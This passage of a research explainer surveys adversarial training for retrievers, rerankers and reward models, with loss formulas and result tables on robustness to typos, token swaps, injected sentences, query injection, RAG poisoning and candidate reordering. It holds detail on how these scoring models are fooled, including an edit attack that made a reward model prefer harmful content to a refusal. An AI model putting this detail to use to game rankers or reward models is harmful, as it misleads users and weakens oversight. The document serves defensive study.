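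For images, a few gradient steps solve the inner problem reasonably well because pixel values vary continuously. Text changes one whole token at a time, so the attacker has to search. When Tamber and colleagues tested a 3B reward model with HotFlip, searching for attacks on 300 responses took about 24 hours on one H100 GPU. At that rate, attacking all of the more than 200,000 responses in their training data would take about two years. The model would also change during training, so earlier results would become out of date. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) makes the general point that more sophisticated attacks are harder to turn into training methods.

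Another difficulty is that replacing a word can change what a text means, and it is hard to know without asking a person whether the old label still applies (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019, *FreeLB*). Scoring models partly avoid this problem because a random typo or an unrelated sentence almost never makes a passage more relevant or an answer better. Training can therefore penalise any rise in score after such an edit without needing a new label.

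Tamber and colleagues change each text once, using little compute, and add a term to the loss, rather than searching for the worst manipulation. In the table, a pass means running a text forwards through the network and computing gradients backwards. The last column is an estimate based on the procedures they describe.

| Training method | What changes | What the added loss penalises | Extra work per text |
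|---|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary | one random character or word edit | the edited text outscoring the original | one pass |
| HotFlip | one token swap chosen by gradient | the edited text outscoring the original | two passes |
| Sentence injection | one unrelated sentence added | the longer text outscoring the original | one pass |
| Query injection | the query added to an irrelevant passage | that passage outscoring the relevant one | one pass |
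| PGD | all token embeddings, slightly | the ordinary loss on the shifted embeddings | two passes |
| Paraphrasing | the whole text reworded | any difference between the two scores | one pass, plus writing the paraphrase |

None of these methods trains on MLM swaps, although the study uses them as an attack. A plausible replacement word can make a passage slightly more relevant, and Tamber and colleagues note that many score rises after a single MLM swap may be legitimate. Penalising every such rise would sometimes penalise the model for correctly giving a more relevant passage a higher score.

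### A penalty for outscoring the original

Rudimentary, HotFlip and sentence-injection training all use the same penalty. If $x$ is a passage or response and $x'$ is its manipulated version, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + w\,\max\big(0,\; s(x')-s(x)\big)^2$$

where $s$ is the model's score and $w$ is a weight that sets the training strength. This is a squared hinge penalty. It is zero as long as the manipulated text scores no higher than the original, so the model is free to treat a typo as harmless. Above that point it grows with the square of the rise, and one large rise costs more than several small ones.

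Training can reduce the penalty by lowering $s(x')$ or, unless the code holds $s(x)$ fixed, by raising $s(x)$. For an irrelevant passage, the ordinary loss counteracts the rise by pushing $s(x)$ down. For a relevant passage or a chosen response, the penalty and the ordinary loss both push $s(x)$ up.

Tamber and colleagues took the injected sentences from MS MARCO passages and English Wikipedia, keeping those with 30–300 characters, at least five words, a verb and a noun. They used separate sets for training and testing, so a model can't pass the test by memorising sentences, although it could still learn what sentences from these two sources look like.

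**Working through the numbers.** Suppose a typo raises a bad answer's reward from 2.0 to 2.3. The rise is 0.3, and its square is 0.09. At the medium training strength for rudimentary edits, the reward model's weight is $2^{-1}$, so the penalty is

$$0.5\times 0.3^2 = 0.045$$

Now suppose a typo raises an irrelevant passage's cosine by 0.003. With the same weight of 0.5, the penalty would be 0.0000045. The base retriever's loss on held-out data is 0.879, so a penalty that small would have no noticeable effect on training. The retriever's actual medium weight is $2^{16}$, or 65,536, which gives

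$$65{,}536\times 0.003^2 \approx 0.59$$

The retriever's low temperature probably explains most of the difference between the two weights. Its main loss divides every cosine by 0.01, so a cosine rise of 0.003 affects that loss as much as a rise of 0.3 would without the division. The penalty squares the rise, so this factor of 100 becomes 10,000. Dividing the retriever's weight by 10,000 gives about 6.6, much closer to the reward model's 0.5 and the reranker's 2.

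This explanation assumes that the penalty uses raw cosines. Tamber and colleagues don't state this, but the size of the weight makes it likely. If the cosines were first divided by 0.01, the penalty for the same typo would be about 5,900, thousands of times the ordinary loss, and training would do little except reduce the penalty.

### A different rule for the query

Adding the query to a passage is a different kind of change from adding a typo. Words shared with the query are usually real evidence of relevance. Tamber and colleagues therefore allow the score to rise, but not above the score of the relevant passage. If $n$ is an irrelevant passage, $n_q$ the same passage with the query inserted, and $p$ the relevant passage, the penalty is

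$$w\,\max\big(0,\; s(n_q)-s(p)\big)^2$$

Suppose a relevant passage has a cosine of 0.80 and an irrelevant one has 0.70. If inserting the query into the irrelevant passage raises its cosine to 0.78, there is no penalty. If the cosine rises to 0.81, the penalty at the retriever's medium injection weight of 1,024 is $1{,}024\times 0.01^2$, or about 0.10. The ordinary hinge would give a penalty of about 6.6 for the rise to 0.78, even though the ranking was still correct.

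This rule matches the study's first-place criterion for query injection, so it doesn't address an injected passage that ranks second. It also depends on correct labels, because a passage that annotators wrongly marked irrelevant may rightly outscore the one labelled relevant once it contains the query. The corrected labels in the RLHN training data reduce this risk. Reward models don't use this rule because the study defines query injection only for search.

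### Shifting the embeddings

Training can also avoid the search problem by changing the token embeddings instead of the text. Embeddings, like pixels, can vary continuously, so training can shift them slightly in a direction that worsens the model's scoring, even though the shifted vectors no longer correspond to real words.

**FGSM.** The idea comes from image recognition, where Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. As *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) sets it out, the attack is a single step:

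$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves each number in the input by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss for the correct label $y$. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that repeatedly retraining on such inputs protects a model against FGSM, but not necessarily against other attacks. The retraining loss is the loss on the clean input plus a constant times the loss on the perturbed one. The perturbation depends on the model's parameters, but according to *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, training treats it as fixed when computing the update.

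**PGD and FreeLB.** Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps. In the version that Zhu and colleagues use for text, $\delta$ is the shift of the token embeddings $X$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that shift:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right)$$

Each step has length $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ shortens any shift longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$, so the shifted embeddings stay within $\epsilon$ of the originals.

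Finding the shift in $K$ steps requires $K$ passes through the network. Each backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings also provides the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these parameter gradients from all $K$ points and then updates the model once, as if the batch were $K$ times larger.

The passes still take a lot of compute. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on formal reasoning, used FreeLB on a smaller model. FreeLB got a ranking score of 57.53, the same as a loss that rewards consistent predictions and takes less compute. The team dropped FreeLB for the larger model because of its training time.

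Zhu and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy rather than security. In image recognition, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet in the work they cite. Their language models, however, improved. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, FreeLB raised BERT-base's score from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, from 88.5 to 88.8. One of RoBERTa's largest gains was on a grammar task with only 8,500 training examples, where its score on development data rose from 67.6 to 71.1. On a task with 393,000 examples, its accuracy rose from 90.2% to 90.6%. The tasks use different measures, but the pattern suggests that the shifts work partly by preventing overfitting.

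**ALUM** applies the same idea to pre-training as well as fine-tuning. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) introduced the method and reports gains on both ordinary and adversarial tests. Continuing RoBERTa's pre-training with ALUM improved the model, but continuing its ordinary pre-training did not.

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that changing the input text during training made models more robust to edited text than shifting the embeddings did, but embedding shifts did more for generalisation, meaning performance on new data.

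*A Study on FGSM Adversarial Training for Neural Retrieval* (Lupart and Clinchant, 2023) applied FGSM to search models, in response to evidence that they are brittle when faced with typos, unfamiliar kinds of data or malicious attacks. Tamber and colleagues describe the work as using FGSM to improve effectiveness rather than adversarial robustness, and say that nobody had previously studied PGD as a defence for dense retrievers, rerankers or reward models.

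**One step of PGD.** The unified study uses a cheap version of PGD training:

1. Choose a random shift $\delta_0$ of the token embeddings, no longer than $\epsilon$.
2. Run the model on the shifted embeddings and compute the gradient of the softmax cross-entropy loss.
3. Take one step that raises the loss, shortening the shift if it is now longer than $\epsilon$. Call the result $\delta_1$.
4. Update the model to reduce $L(X)+L(X+\delta_1)$.

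The radius $\epsilon$ sets the training strength. The shift applies to every token in the batch, including query and prompt tokens, which the other methods don't change. A single step can lower the relevant passage's score, raise the irrelevant passages' scores and move the query all at once, whereas the hinge compares each text only with its own original.

The toy retriever from the HotFlip example shows how small these shifts are. The passage "trees grow" scores 0.333 for the caffeine query. Moving the embedding of "grow" by 0.1 in the direction of the gradient raises the score to 0.349. Replacing "grow" with "coffee" instead raises it to 0.667, but the two tokens' embeddings are 2.83 apart, far outside a ball of radius 0.1.

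An adversary that can shift embeddings only a short distance can choose any direction but usually can't reach even the nearest real token. Zhu and colleagues call their embedding adversary strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can produce vectors that no word has. That would be true only if the shift could be any length. PGD training makes the score change less steeply around each training text, which may well help against token swaps but doesn't guarantee robustness to changes as large as a swap.

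Training with one-step FGSM also risks "catastrophic overfitting", in which the model suddenly becomes vulnerable to attacks that take several steps (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022, *Make Some Noise*). Starting from a random shift seemed to prevent this at first, but later work found that it returned with larger perturbations. The unified study uses a random start and small radii. Its tests only use edited text, so they wouldn't directly show whether a model had become vulnerable to multi-step embedding attacks. An outsider who can only publish text couldn't carry out such an attack.

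### Equal scores for paraphrases

Paraphrase training penalises any difference between the scores of a text and a reworded version $\tilde{x}$:

$$w\,\big(s(x)-s(\tilde{x})\big)^2$$

Unlike the hinge, this penalty also applies when the changed text scores lower. If a response scores 2.0 and its paraphrase 1.7, the hinge is zero, but the squared difference is 0.09. Wu and colleagues had already suggested in reWordBench that reward models should give paraphrases similar scores.

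Tamber and colleagues generated the paraphrases with Gemma 3, a family of open language models, using the 27B version for reward models and the 12B version for search. They instructed Gemma not to add, remove or change any information, and to preserve errors in the original. Preserving errors matters because a paraphrase that corrected a mistake would deserve a higher score.

This method fits search better than reward modelling. Two passages with the same facts are about equally relevant to a query, but the quality of a response can depend partly on its wording. A clumsy paraphrase of a poem or a joke ought to score lower than the original, and the squared penalty discourages that difference in scores. Paraphrasing gave the least reliable protection of the methods in the unified study.

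### Choosing the training strength

Tamber and colleagues tried a range of weights and radii for each model. They chose the medium strength to minimise the loss on held-out clean data. The low and high strengths had to differ from it by at least a factor of two, with a clean loss that was higher than at medium strength but still lower than the base model's. These are the medium settings:

| Method | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model (3B) |
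|---|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary ($w$) | 65,536 | 2 | 0.5 |
| HotFlip ($w$) | 512 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Injection ($w$) | 1,024 | 32 | 2 |
| Paraphrasing ($w$) | 2,048 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| PGD ($\epsilon$) | 0.0039 | 0.0020 | 0.00012 |

Dividing the retriever's weights by 10,000, as before, puts them on roughly the same scale as the others. Its HotFlip weight becomes 0.05, compared with 6.6 for rudimentary edits. A swap chosen by gradient probably raises the retriever's score much more than a random edit does, so a smaller weight has the same effect in training. The reward model has the same weight for both methods, which fits the earlier finding that knowing its gradient hardly helps an attacker. But the reranker's two weights are also equal, even though HotFlip did help against it, so this can't be the whole explanation.

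The reward model's tiny paraphrasing weight suggests that its scores change a lot when a text is reworded, or that some of those score changes are correct. The PGD radii are harder to compare because the models' token embeddings may differ in length.

The medium setting is the value that most improves the clean loss, not one that gives a particular amount of protection, so medium-strength PGD and medium-strength rudimentary training are not equally strong defences. A developer who cared more about robustness might choose larger values for either. The rule for the high settings also had exceptions. At high strength, the retriever's clean loss was 0.881 with rudimentary training and 0.883 with PGD, both slightly above the base model's 0.879. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023) describes the same trade-off between robustness and accuracy in ranking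 models.

The runs that used the most compute combined the rudimentary, HotFlip, injection and PGD methods. They took about 20 hours on one H100 for the retriever, 40 hours on four H100s for the reranker, and 9 hours on four for the 3B reward model. Many research groups could run this training, mainly because each text gets a single change instead of a full search.

### Harder negatives

Another approach keeps the ordinary loss but uses harder wrong answers in the training data. These hard negatives are irrelevant passages, or worse responses, that look good enough to fool the model. Search developers have long used them to improve ranking, even in systems that no one was attacking.

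Papers sometimes also describe hard-negative training as adversarial training. In *Towards Robust Ranker for Text Retrieval*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a reranker with what they call a multi-adversarial strategy, using several retrievers to find passages likely to fool it. The reranker achieved state-of-the-art ranking quality at the time. But the difficult passages were unmanipulated text from an ordinary collection, so this result provides little evidence about resistance to manipulated text. Tran and colleagues' survey lists hard-negative training separately from training on small perturbations such as typos.

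A worst-case perturbation is a small change to a training text, chosen to exploit the current model's weaknesses. It doesn't need a new label because the original text provides the comparison. Hard negatives are complete texts that can be very different from anything else in the batch. Someone has to know that they are wrong, which is hard in search, as the mislabelled passages in MS MARCO show. They also cover only the mistakes that someone thought to include. For reward models, an adversarial policy can find some of the mistakes people missed by learning to write bad responses that score high.

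**Poisoned passages as negatives.** Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, trained a retriever to rank false passages below true ones. They asked a language model to rewrite relevant passages in three ways: adding invented statements, reversing key facts, or introducing misleading steps of reasoning. They then trained a small retriever on groups of three texts: a query $q$, the true passage $d^+$ and a negative $d^-$. In 30% of the groups, the negative was the false rewrite of that same passage. In the rest, it was a random clean passage. The loss is

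$$\max\big(0,\; s(q,d^-)-s(q,d^+)+0.2\big)$$

If the true passage has a cosine of 0.80 and the false one 0.75, the ranking is correct, but the loss is still 0.15 because it reaches zero only when the true passage's cosine is at least 0.2 higher. The hinge loss in the unified study has no such margin.

The training helped, but the attack still succeeded 7.2% of the time on Natural Questions with 10% poisoning. A second defence reduced this to zero. It removes each retrieved passage in turn, checks how the language model's answer changes, and discards the passage with the most suspicious effect. With five retrieved passages, the language model has to run six times before it writes the final answer.

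It isn't clear what the retriever learned. Reversing a fact can leave the topic and nearly all the words the same, and a small retriever has little basis for telling the true version from the false one. It may have learned to detect the language model's writing style, or memorised the true passages. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that memorisation is possible and don't claim that the training works on other data. They also exclude attacks that use gradients.

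The poisoned passages were not a very demanding test either. Even without any defence, the attack success rate against BM25 was zero with up to 20% poisoning and 1.1% with 30%.

**Copies of the question.** In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that resembles query injection but doesn't need an attacker. Many newer retrievers accept an instruction with each query, such as a request to find the answer to a question. If the collection also contains a paraphrase of the question, the retriever should still rank the answer higher. Most of the eight models they tested did badly at this.

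They attribute the problem to training data in which the wrong candidates are nearly always other possible answers, so the model never has to learn that a restated question isn't an answer. They fine-tuned the 0.6B version of Qwen3-Embedding with paraphrased questions, which they call distractors. Each correct answer came with eight random negatives, and in half of the examples a distractor replaced one of them. The training also included a similarity task in which the paraphrase was the correct result, so the model had to use the instruction to tell the two tasks apart.

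The table shows how often the correct text ranked first. SQuAD is a question-answering dataset, and Tatoeba tests whether a model can find a sentence's translation. The Tatoeba figures are averages over eight languages.

| Added to the collection | SQuAD: before → after | Tatoeba: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% → 70.6% | 84.4% → 83.7% |
| Other queries at random | 68.5% → 70.2% | 76.9% → 83.3% |
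| A paraphrase of each query | 1.4% → 47.0% | 10.2% → 56.9% |

The distractors caused the improvement. When Myntti and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same data without them, its results on paraphrases did not improve. Most of the gain came in the first 5,000 training steps, about 30% of one pass through the data. The model became only slightly worse at ordinary searches.

Even after training, the correct answer came first in less than half of the SQuAD searches with paraphrases. The model also improved only slightly on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions it had not trained on. A bare paraphrase is also easier to recognise than an advertisement with the query inserted. The results make it plausible that similar training would help against query injection, but the experiment doesn't test that.

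### Keeping the order of candidates from mattering

Most of the rerankers discussed so far score one passage at a time. A listwise reranker, such as RankZephyr, reads all the candidates in one prompt, which lets it compare them directly but also makes each score depend on where the candidate appears. *Ranked by Position* (Zhang, Cheng and Chen, 2026) showed that an attacker can exploit this dependence in recommendation systems without changing any text. The attacker must be able to choose the order of the candidates in the prompt, for example by calling a shared ranking service.

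The reranker, built on Llama-3.2-3B, ranked lists of 25 items. Each of 300 lists had one target, an item in which the user had no recorded interest, and the reranker ranked each list in 50 random input orders. An attack succeeded if the target's average rank was outside the top five but at least one order put it in the top five. On the MovieLens film dataset, attacks succeeded for 12.0% of targets.

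Training on shuffled lists only reduced the success rate to 11.7%. This may be because the ranking loss compares only items with different relevance labels, so it doesn't directly constrain how irrelevant items are ordered among themselves. Their relative scores can still depend on position without adding to the loss.

A consistency penalty does constrain them. During training, the model scores the same candidates in two different orders, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. A softmax turns each set of scores into probabilities, $p^{(\pi_1)}$ and $p^{(\pi_2)}$, and the training loss becomes

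$$L_{\text{rank}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(\pi_1)}\,\|\,p^{(\pi_2)}\big)$$

where $\lambda$ was 1 in the experiments. If two candidates get probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 in one order but 0.5 each in the other, the penalty is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5}\approx 0.082$$

This penalty is zero only when the probabilities match. Like the paraphrase penalty, it penalizes differences in both directions, but this is better justified here because reordering a list doesn't change the items in it.

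Zhang and colleagues compared this penalty with a reranker designed so that the order cannot affect the scores. Each cell shows the attack success rate, followed by NDCG@10, the measure of ranking quality, multiplied by 100.

| Reranker | Films | Books | Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.0% / 82.9 | 48.0% / 61.8 | 29.7% / 44.9 |
| Consistency penalty | 0.7% / 77.7 | 6.7% / 55.2 | 4.7% / 42.4 |
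| Order-independent design | 0.0% / 78.4 | 0.0% / 51.0 | 0.3% / 42.4 |

The penalty removes most of the vulnerability but considerably lowers ranking quality. For films, the order-independent design does better on both measures, so there is little reason to prefer the penalty. For books, the penalty keeps more of the ranking quality, but 6.7% of the attacks still work. Those attacks used random orders, so an attacker who searched for effective orders would probably succeed more often.

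Telling the model to ignore the order did not help. The success rate on films stayed between 12.0% and 13.0% across five wordings of the instruction. A reranker that scores each item separately, like the one in the unified study, isn't vulnerable to this attack, but its ranking quality on films was lower still in this experiment, at 76.3.

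## What each training method protects against and what it misses

A developer can't know in advance which attack a scoring model will face, so it matters whether training against one attack also protects against others, which researchers call robustness transfer. Tamber and colleagues were the first to test it on text-scoring models. They trained a retriever, a reranker and a 3B reward model with each of five methods at low, medium and high strength, for a total of 48 models including the three base models. They tried five attacks on each model, except the reward models, which they did not test against query injection.

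### Reading the correlations

To check whether stronger training gives more protection, they used Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which compares the order of two lists and ignores the size of the gaps. Suppose random edits take 60 steps to lift a passage to first place on the base model, then 110, 160 and 260 steps on the models trained at low, medium and high strength. The two orders match, so $\rho$ is 1. If the low-strength model took 160 steps and the medium one 110, two models would each be one rank out of place:

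$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15} = 0.8$$

Here $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. Tamber and colleagues analyzed individual queries and prompts, and their published figures appear to be averages of correlations like this one.

They measured robustness to edit attacks mainly by the number of steps an attack needs, so a positive correlation is good. For injection attacks, they used the success rate, so a negative correlation is good.

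| Model and attack | Rudimentary training | HotFlip training | PGD training | Injection training | Paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retriever** | | | | | |
| Rudimentary edits (steps) | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| MLM swaps (steps) | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sentence injection (success) | −0.28 | −0.10 | −0.58 | −0.96 | −0.35 |
| **Reranker** | | | | | |
| Rudimentary edits (steps) | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
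| MLM swaps (steps) | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Sentence injection (success) | 0.32 | 0.05 | −0.17 | −0.76 | −0.11 |
| **Reward model** | | | | | |
| Rudimentary edits (steps) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| MLM swaps (steps) | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Sentence injection (success) | −0.17 | −0.28 | 0.07 | −0.42 | −0.03 |

The reranker's 0.94 means that stronger rudimentary training made random edits take longer to work for nearly every query. The 0.32 in the same column means that stronger rudimentary training tended to go with more successful sentence injections.

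The full set has 70 correlations. Even if none of the training had any effect, three or four would look significant at a 5% threshold. Tamber and colleagues applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a very strict threshold for the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the others. Their test was one-sided, so it could confirm improvements but not harm, and it can't show whether the 0.32 is more than noise.

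A high correlation also doesn't mean a large gain. HotFlip training correlates with robustness to HotFlip swaps at 0.81 on the retriever and 0.87 on the reward model. At high strength, the average number of steps rises from 16.2 to only 21.8 on the retriever, but from 93.8 to 382 on the reward model.

### Protection against edits

The next table shows the results of the three edit attacks after high-strength training. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the average number of steps, with a failed attempt counted as 512 steps.

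| Model | Training | Rudimentary edits | HotFlip swaps | MLM swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | none | 99.7% (62.7) | 100% (16.2) | 100% (33.9) |
| | rudimentary | 78.0% (263) | 100% (24.3) | 99.7% (46.2) |
| | HotFlip | 99.0% (75.9) | 100% (21.8) | 99.7% (38.8) |
| | PGD | 94.2% (124) | 100% (21.8) | 100% (41.2) |
| Reranker | none | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (61.8) | 93.8% (87.6) |
| | rudimentary | 30.2% (450) | 92.1% (168) | 88.7% (138) |
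| | HotFlip | 85.2% (204) | 89.0% (188) | 92.8% (107) |
| | PGD | 86.3% (213) | 97.6% (76.7) | 93.5% (102) |
| Reward model | none | 93.3% (97.9) | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) |
| | rudimentary | 29.7% (408) | 70.0% (281) | 95.0% (106) |
| | HotFlip | 30.3% (403) | 42.0% (382) | 89.7% (140) |
| | PGD | 85.7% (168) | 91.3% (132) | 97.3% (66.5) |

Rudimentary training cuts the success rate of random edits on the reranker from 94.2% to 30.2%, and HotFlip training cuts the success rate of HotFlip swaps on the reward model from 95.3% to 42.0%. These are large reductions for methods that change each training text only once.

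Each of the two methods also protects against the other's attack. Rudimentary training uses no gradients, but it raises the number of steps HotFlip swaps take on the reranker from 61.8 to 168, not far below the 188 with HotFlip training. On the retriever, it does slightly better than HotFlip training against HotFlip swaps. On the reward model, however, HotFlip training is about as good as rudimentary training against random edits and clearly better against the two kinds of swap.

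"High strength" means different things for different methods. On the reranker, the highest weight for rudimentary training was 1,024 times the lowest, while for HotFlip training it was four times the lowest. Rudimentary training may look better on the reranker partly because Tamber and colleagues could raise its weight further within their limits on the clean loss.

**MLM swaps.** No method trains on MLM swaps, so they are the clearest test of whether protection transfers to attacks not used in training. Rudimentary and HotFlip training both help, but the attack still succeeds at least 88% of the time on every model in the table. In a separate test, Tamber and colleagues found that a single MLM swap still often raised a text's score after training. As with the base models, some of these rises may be deserved.

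**PGD training** helps more against random edits than against swaps chosen to do damage. On the reranker, it raises the number of steps random edits need from 122 to 213, but the number HotFlip swaps need rises only from 61.8 to 76.7. This is roughly as expected, since a HotFlip swap moves an embedding much further than PGD training does.

**Paraphrasing.** At high strength, paraphrase training leaves the reranker slightly easier to fool than the base model. Random edits fool the trained reranker in 103 steps and HotFlip swaps in 48.1. The gains on the retriever are tiny, as random edits take 66.7 steps instead of 62.7. The range of weights tested was narrow for the retriever and the reward model, with the highest only four times the lowest, but nothing in the results suggests that a larger weight would have helped much.

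Training on random changes looks less effective in work on text classifiers. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained classifiers with up to 11.6 billion parameters on attacked examples. Training against random tokens reduced the success of GCG, a gradient-guided attack related to HotFlip, from above 95% to below 75% on small models, but larger models gained little. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against a weaker attack.

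The difference may come from the loss. Howe and colleagues trained on attacked texts with their correct labels, so a text that the model already classifies correctly and confidently has little effect on training. The penalty in the unified study applies to any rise in score, so even an edit that raises the score too little to change a ranking can contribute to training. Nobody has compared the two losses on the same model, so this explanation is untested.

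### Injection needs its own training

None of this protection carries over reliably to inserted text. The table shows the percentage of cases in which inserting an unrelated sentence raises the score of a good text, at low, medium and high training strength.

| Training | Retriever (base 31.2) | Reranker (base 21.1) | Reward model (base 2.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary | 29.2 / 29.5 / 27.3 | 28.9 / 23.0 / 23.4 | 1.93 / 1.79 / 1.97 |
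| HotFlip | 31.2 / 30.2 / 28.1 | 22.4 / 21.8 / 18.6 | 2.33 / 2.04 / 1.04 |
| PGD | 30.8 / 28.2 / 27.0 | 19.3 / 20.1 / 20.5 | 3.97 / 1.99 / 4.01 |
| Injection | 18.1 / 10.2 / 4.48 | 0.48 / 0.20 / 0.39 | 0.35 / 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Paraphrasing | 30.4 / 29.6 / 28.2 | 23.3 / 21.1 / 18.5 | 2.22 / 2.23 / 2.40 |

Medium-strength injection training cuts the success rate of injection attacks on the reranker from 21.1% to 0.20%. In half of the test versions, a language model had blended the injected sentence into the text, so at most about 0.4% of those can have succeeded. The reranker must therefore have learned more than how to spot a sentence pasted in whole.

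The retriever improves more slowly and still fails 4.48% of the time at high strength, possibly because a retriever computes a passage's vector from the passage alone. It can only check whether a sentence fits the rest of the passage, while a reranker can also compare the sentence with the query.

Query injection follows the same pattern. At medium strength, injection training reduces its success rate from 4.31% to 1.70% on the retriever and from 3.08% to 0.03% on the reranker. Strong PGD training raises the rate on the reranker to 4.86%.

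Tamber and colleagues call this a critical blind spot, because training on gradient-guided attacks or with PGD is the usual way to make language models robust. There is good evidence that such training fails to protect against injection, but weaker evidence that it makes injection easier. The 0.32 correlation for the reranker comes from success rates of 21.1%, 28.9%, 23.0% and 23.4%. The largest rise is at the lowest training strength, which would be unexpected if the training steadily made the model more vulnerable.

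Protection against random edits and HotFlip swaps doesn't carry over to injected advertisements. A model can resist the first two by giving garbled text lower scores, but an injected advertisement is fluent and leaves every word of the original passage in place.

Conversely, injection training does not protect the reranker against edits. The reranker with medium-strength injection training is slightly easier to attack this way than the base model. An attack takes 112 random edits instead of 122, or 52.4 HotFlip swaps instead of 61.8. HotFlip's success rate rises from 97.9% to 100%, but that is a difference of only six attempts out of 291, so it probably indicates a lack of protection more than real damage.

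Research on images had already found that robustness to one kind of perturbation transfers unevenly to others. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic deformations, which bend an image, can transfer poorly to other perturbations and sometimes reduces robustness to them. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), training on visual noise made with Gabor filters helped against many other perturbations, while training on JPEG compression did the most harm.

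Adversarial training can fail when the same attack is moved to a different place in the text. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against strings added to the end of a text. The larger models kept most of their protection when the string was inserted 90% of the way through, but no model was reliably protected when the string came at the start.

### The reward-model exception

On reward models, injection training also seems to help against edits. At medium strength, the number of steps rises from 97.9 to 163 for random edits, from 93.8 to 142 for HotFlip swaps and from 48.6 to 73.5 for MLM swaps. Tamber and colleagues conclude that injection training transfers to these attacks more strongly than PGD training does. The correlations support this. For random edits, the correlation is 0.64 for injection training and 0.40 for PGD training.

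The difference looks much smaller in step counts. At high training strength, random edits need 169 steps after injection training and 168 after PGD training, while HotFlip swaps need 126 and 132, respectively. The higher correlation means that the gains from injection training follow training strength more consistently, not that they are larger.

There is also some doubt about where the gains come from. Compare how many random edits the reward model withstands under the three methods that don't train on edits:

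| Training | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 128 | 163 | 169 |
| PGD | 161 | 148 | 168 |
| Paraphrasing | 158 | 128 | 121 |

The base model withstands 97.9, fewer than any of these. Paraphrase training with a weight of about 0.0005 raises the figure to 158, and larger weights then lower it. Such a small penalty would have to be remarkably effective to cause this increase by itself. Alternatively, the base model may be unusually fragile, since two runs of the same training procedure can produce somewhat different models.

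The significance tests don't settle this, because they measure variation between prompts, not between training runs. Training several base models with different random seeds would settle it. Rudimentary and HotFlip training raise the figure to more than 400 at high strength, far more than variation between training runs could explain, so their protection is not in doubt. The extra protection from injection training is plausible but less certain.

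### How the attack budget changes the result

An attack's success rate depends on how hard the attacker searches, and a small search can make a model look much safer than it is. Tamber and colleagues used random edits, with two search budgets, to attack the base retriever and the retriever with high-strength rudimentary training.

| Search | Maximum texts scored | Base retriever | Trained retriever |
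|---|---|---|---|
| 8 beams, 8 variants each, 128 steps | 8,192 | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| 16 beams, 16 variants each, 512 steps | 131,072 | 99.66% | 78.01% |

Training seems to prevent nearly nine in ten of the attacks that worked on the base model when the attacker uses the smaller search, but it prevents about one in five with the larger search. On the trained retriever, 27 of 291 attempts succeeded with the smaller search and 227 of 291 with the larger.

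Both results are correct for their attack budgets. An attacker who could score only 8,192 versions of a passage would fail most of the time. Quoting 9.28% without the budget would be a mistake, because the figure depends on the budget as well as the retriever.

The number of edits an attack needs is often more informative than its success rate. HotFlip swaps fool the retriever 100% of the time with or without rudimentary training, but the training raises the average number of swaps from 16.2 to 24.3. For random edits, the average rises from 62.7 to 263. Extra edits take the attacker more computing time and damage the text more visibly, so a filter or a human reader is more likely to catch it.

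The average number of steps an attack takes can mislead when many attempts fail. On the reranker with strong rudimentary training, the average of 450 steps mostly reflects failed attempts. Successful attacks took about 307 steps, compared with 98 on the base model. The failed attacks might also have succeeded with more steps. In one of the unified study's examples, a reward model scored a guide to building a generator of racial slurs above a polite refusal only after 4,295 random edits, more than eight times the limit in the main tests.

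*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists the median size of the smallest successful change as one common measure of robustness. A median for edits would avoid the problem of the limit as long as more than half of the attempts succeeded. A curve would be better still, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting the share of inputs that a model still gets right against the size of the change allowed, so that readers can look up the size they care about.

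An attack step also takes far more computation against a 3B model than against a 110M model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for attacks on chatbots by plotting success against the total computation used.

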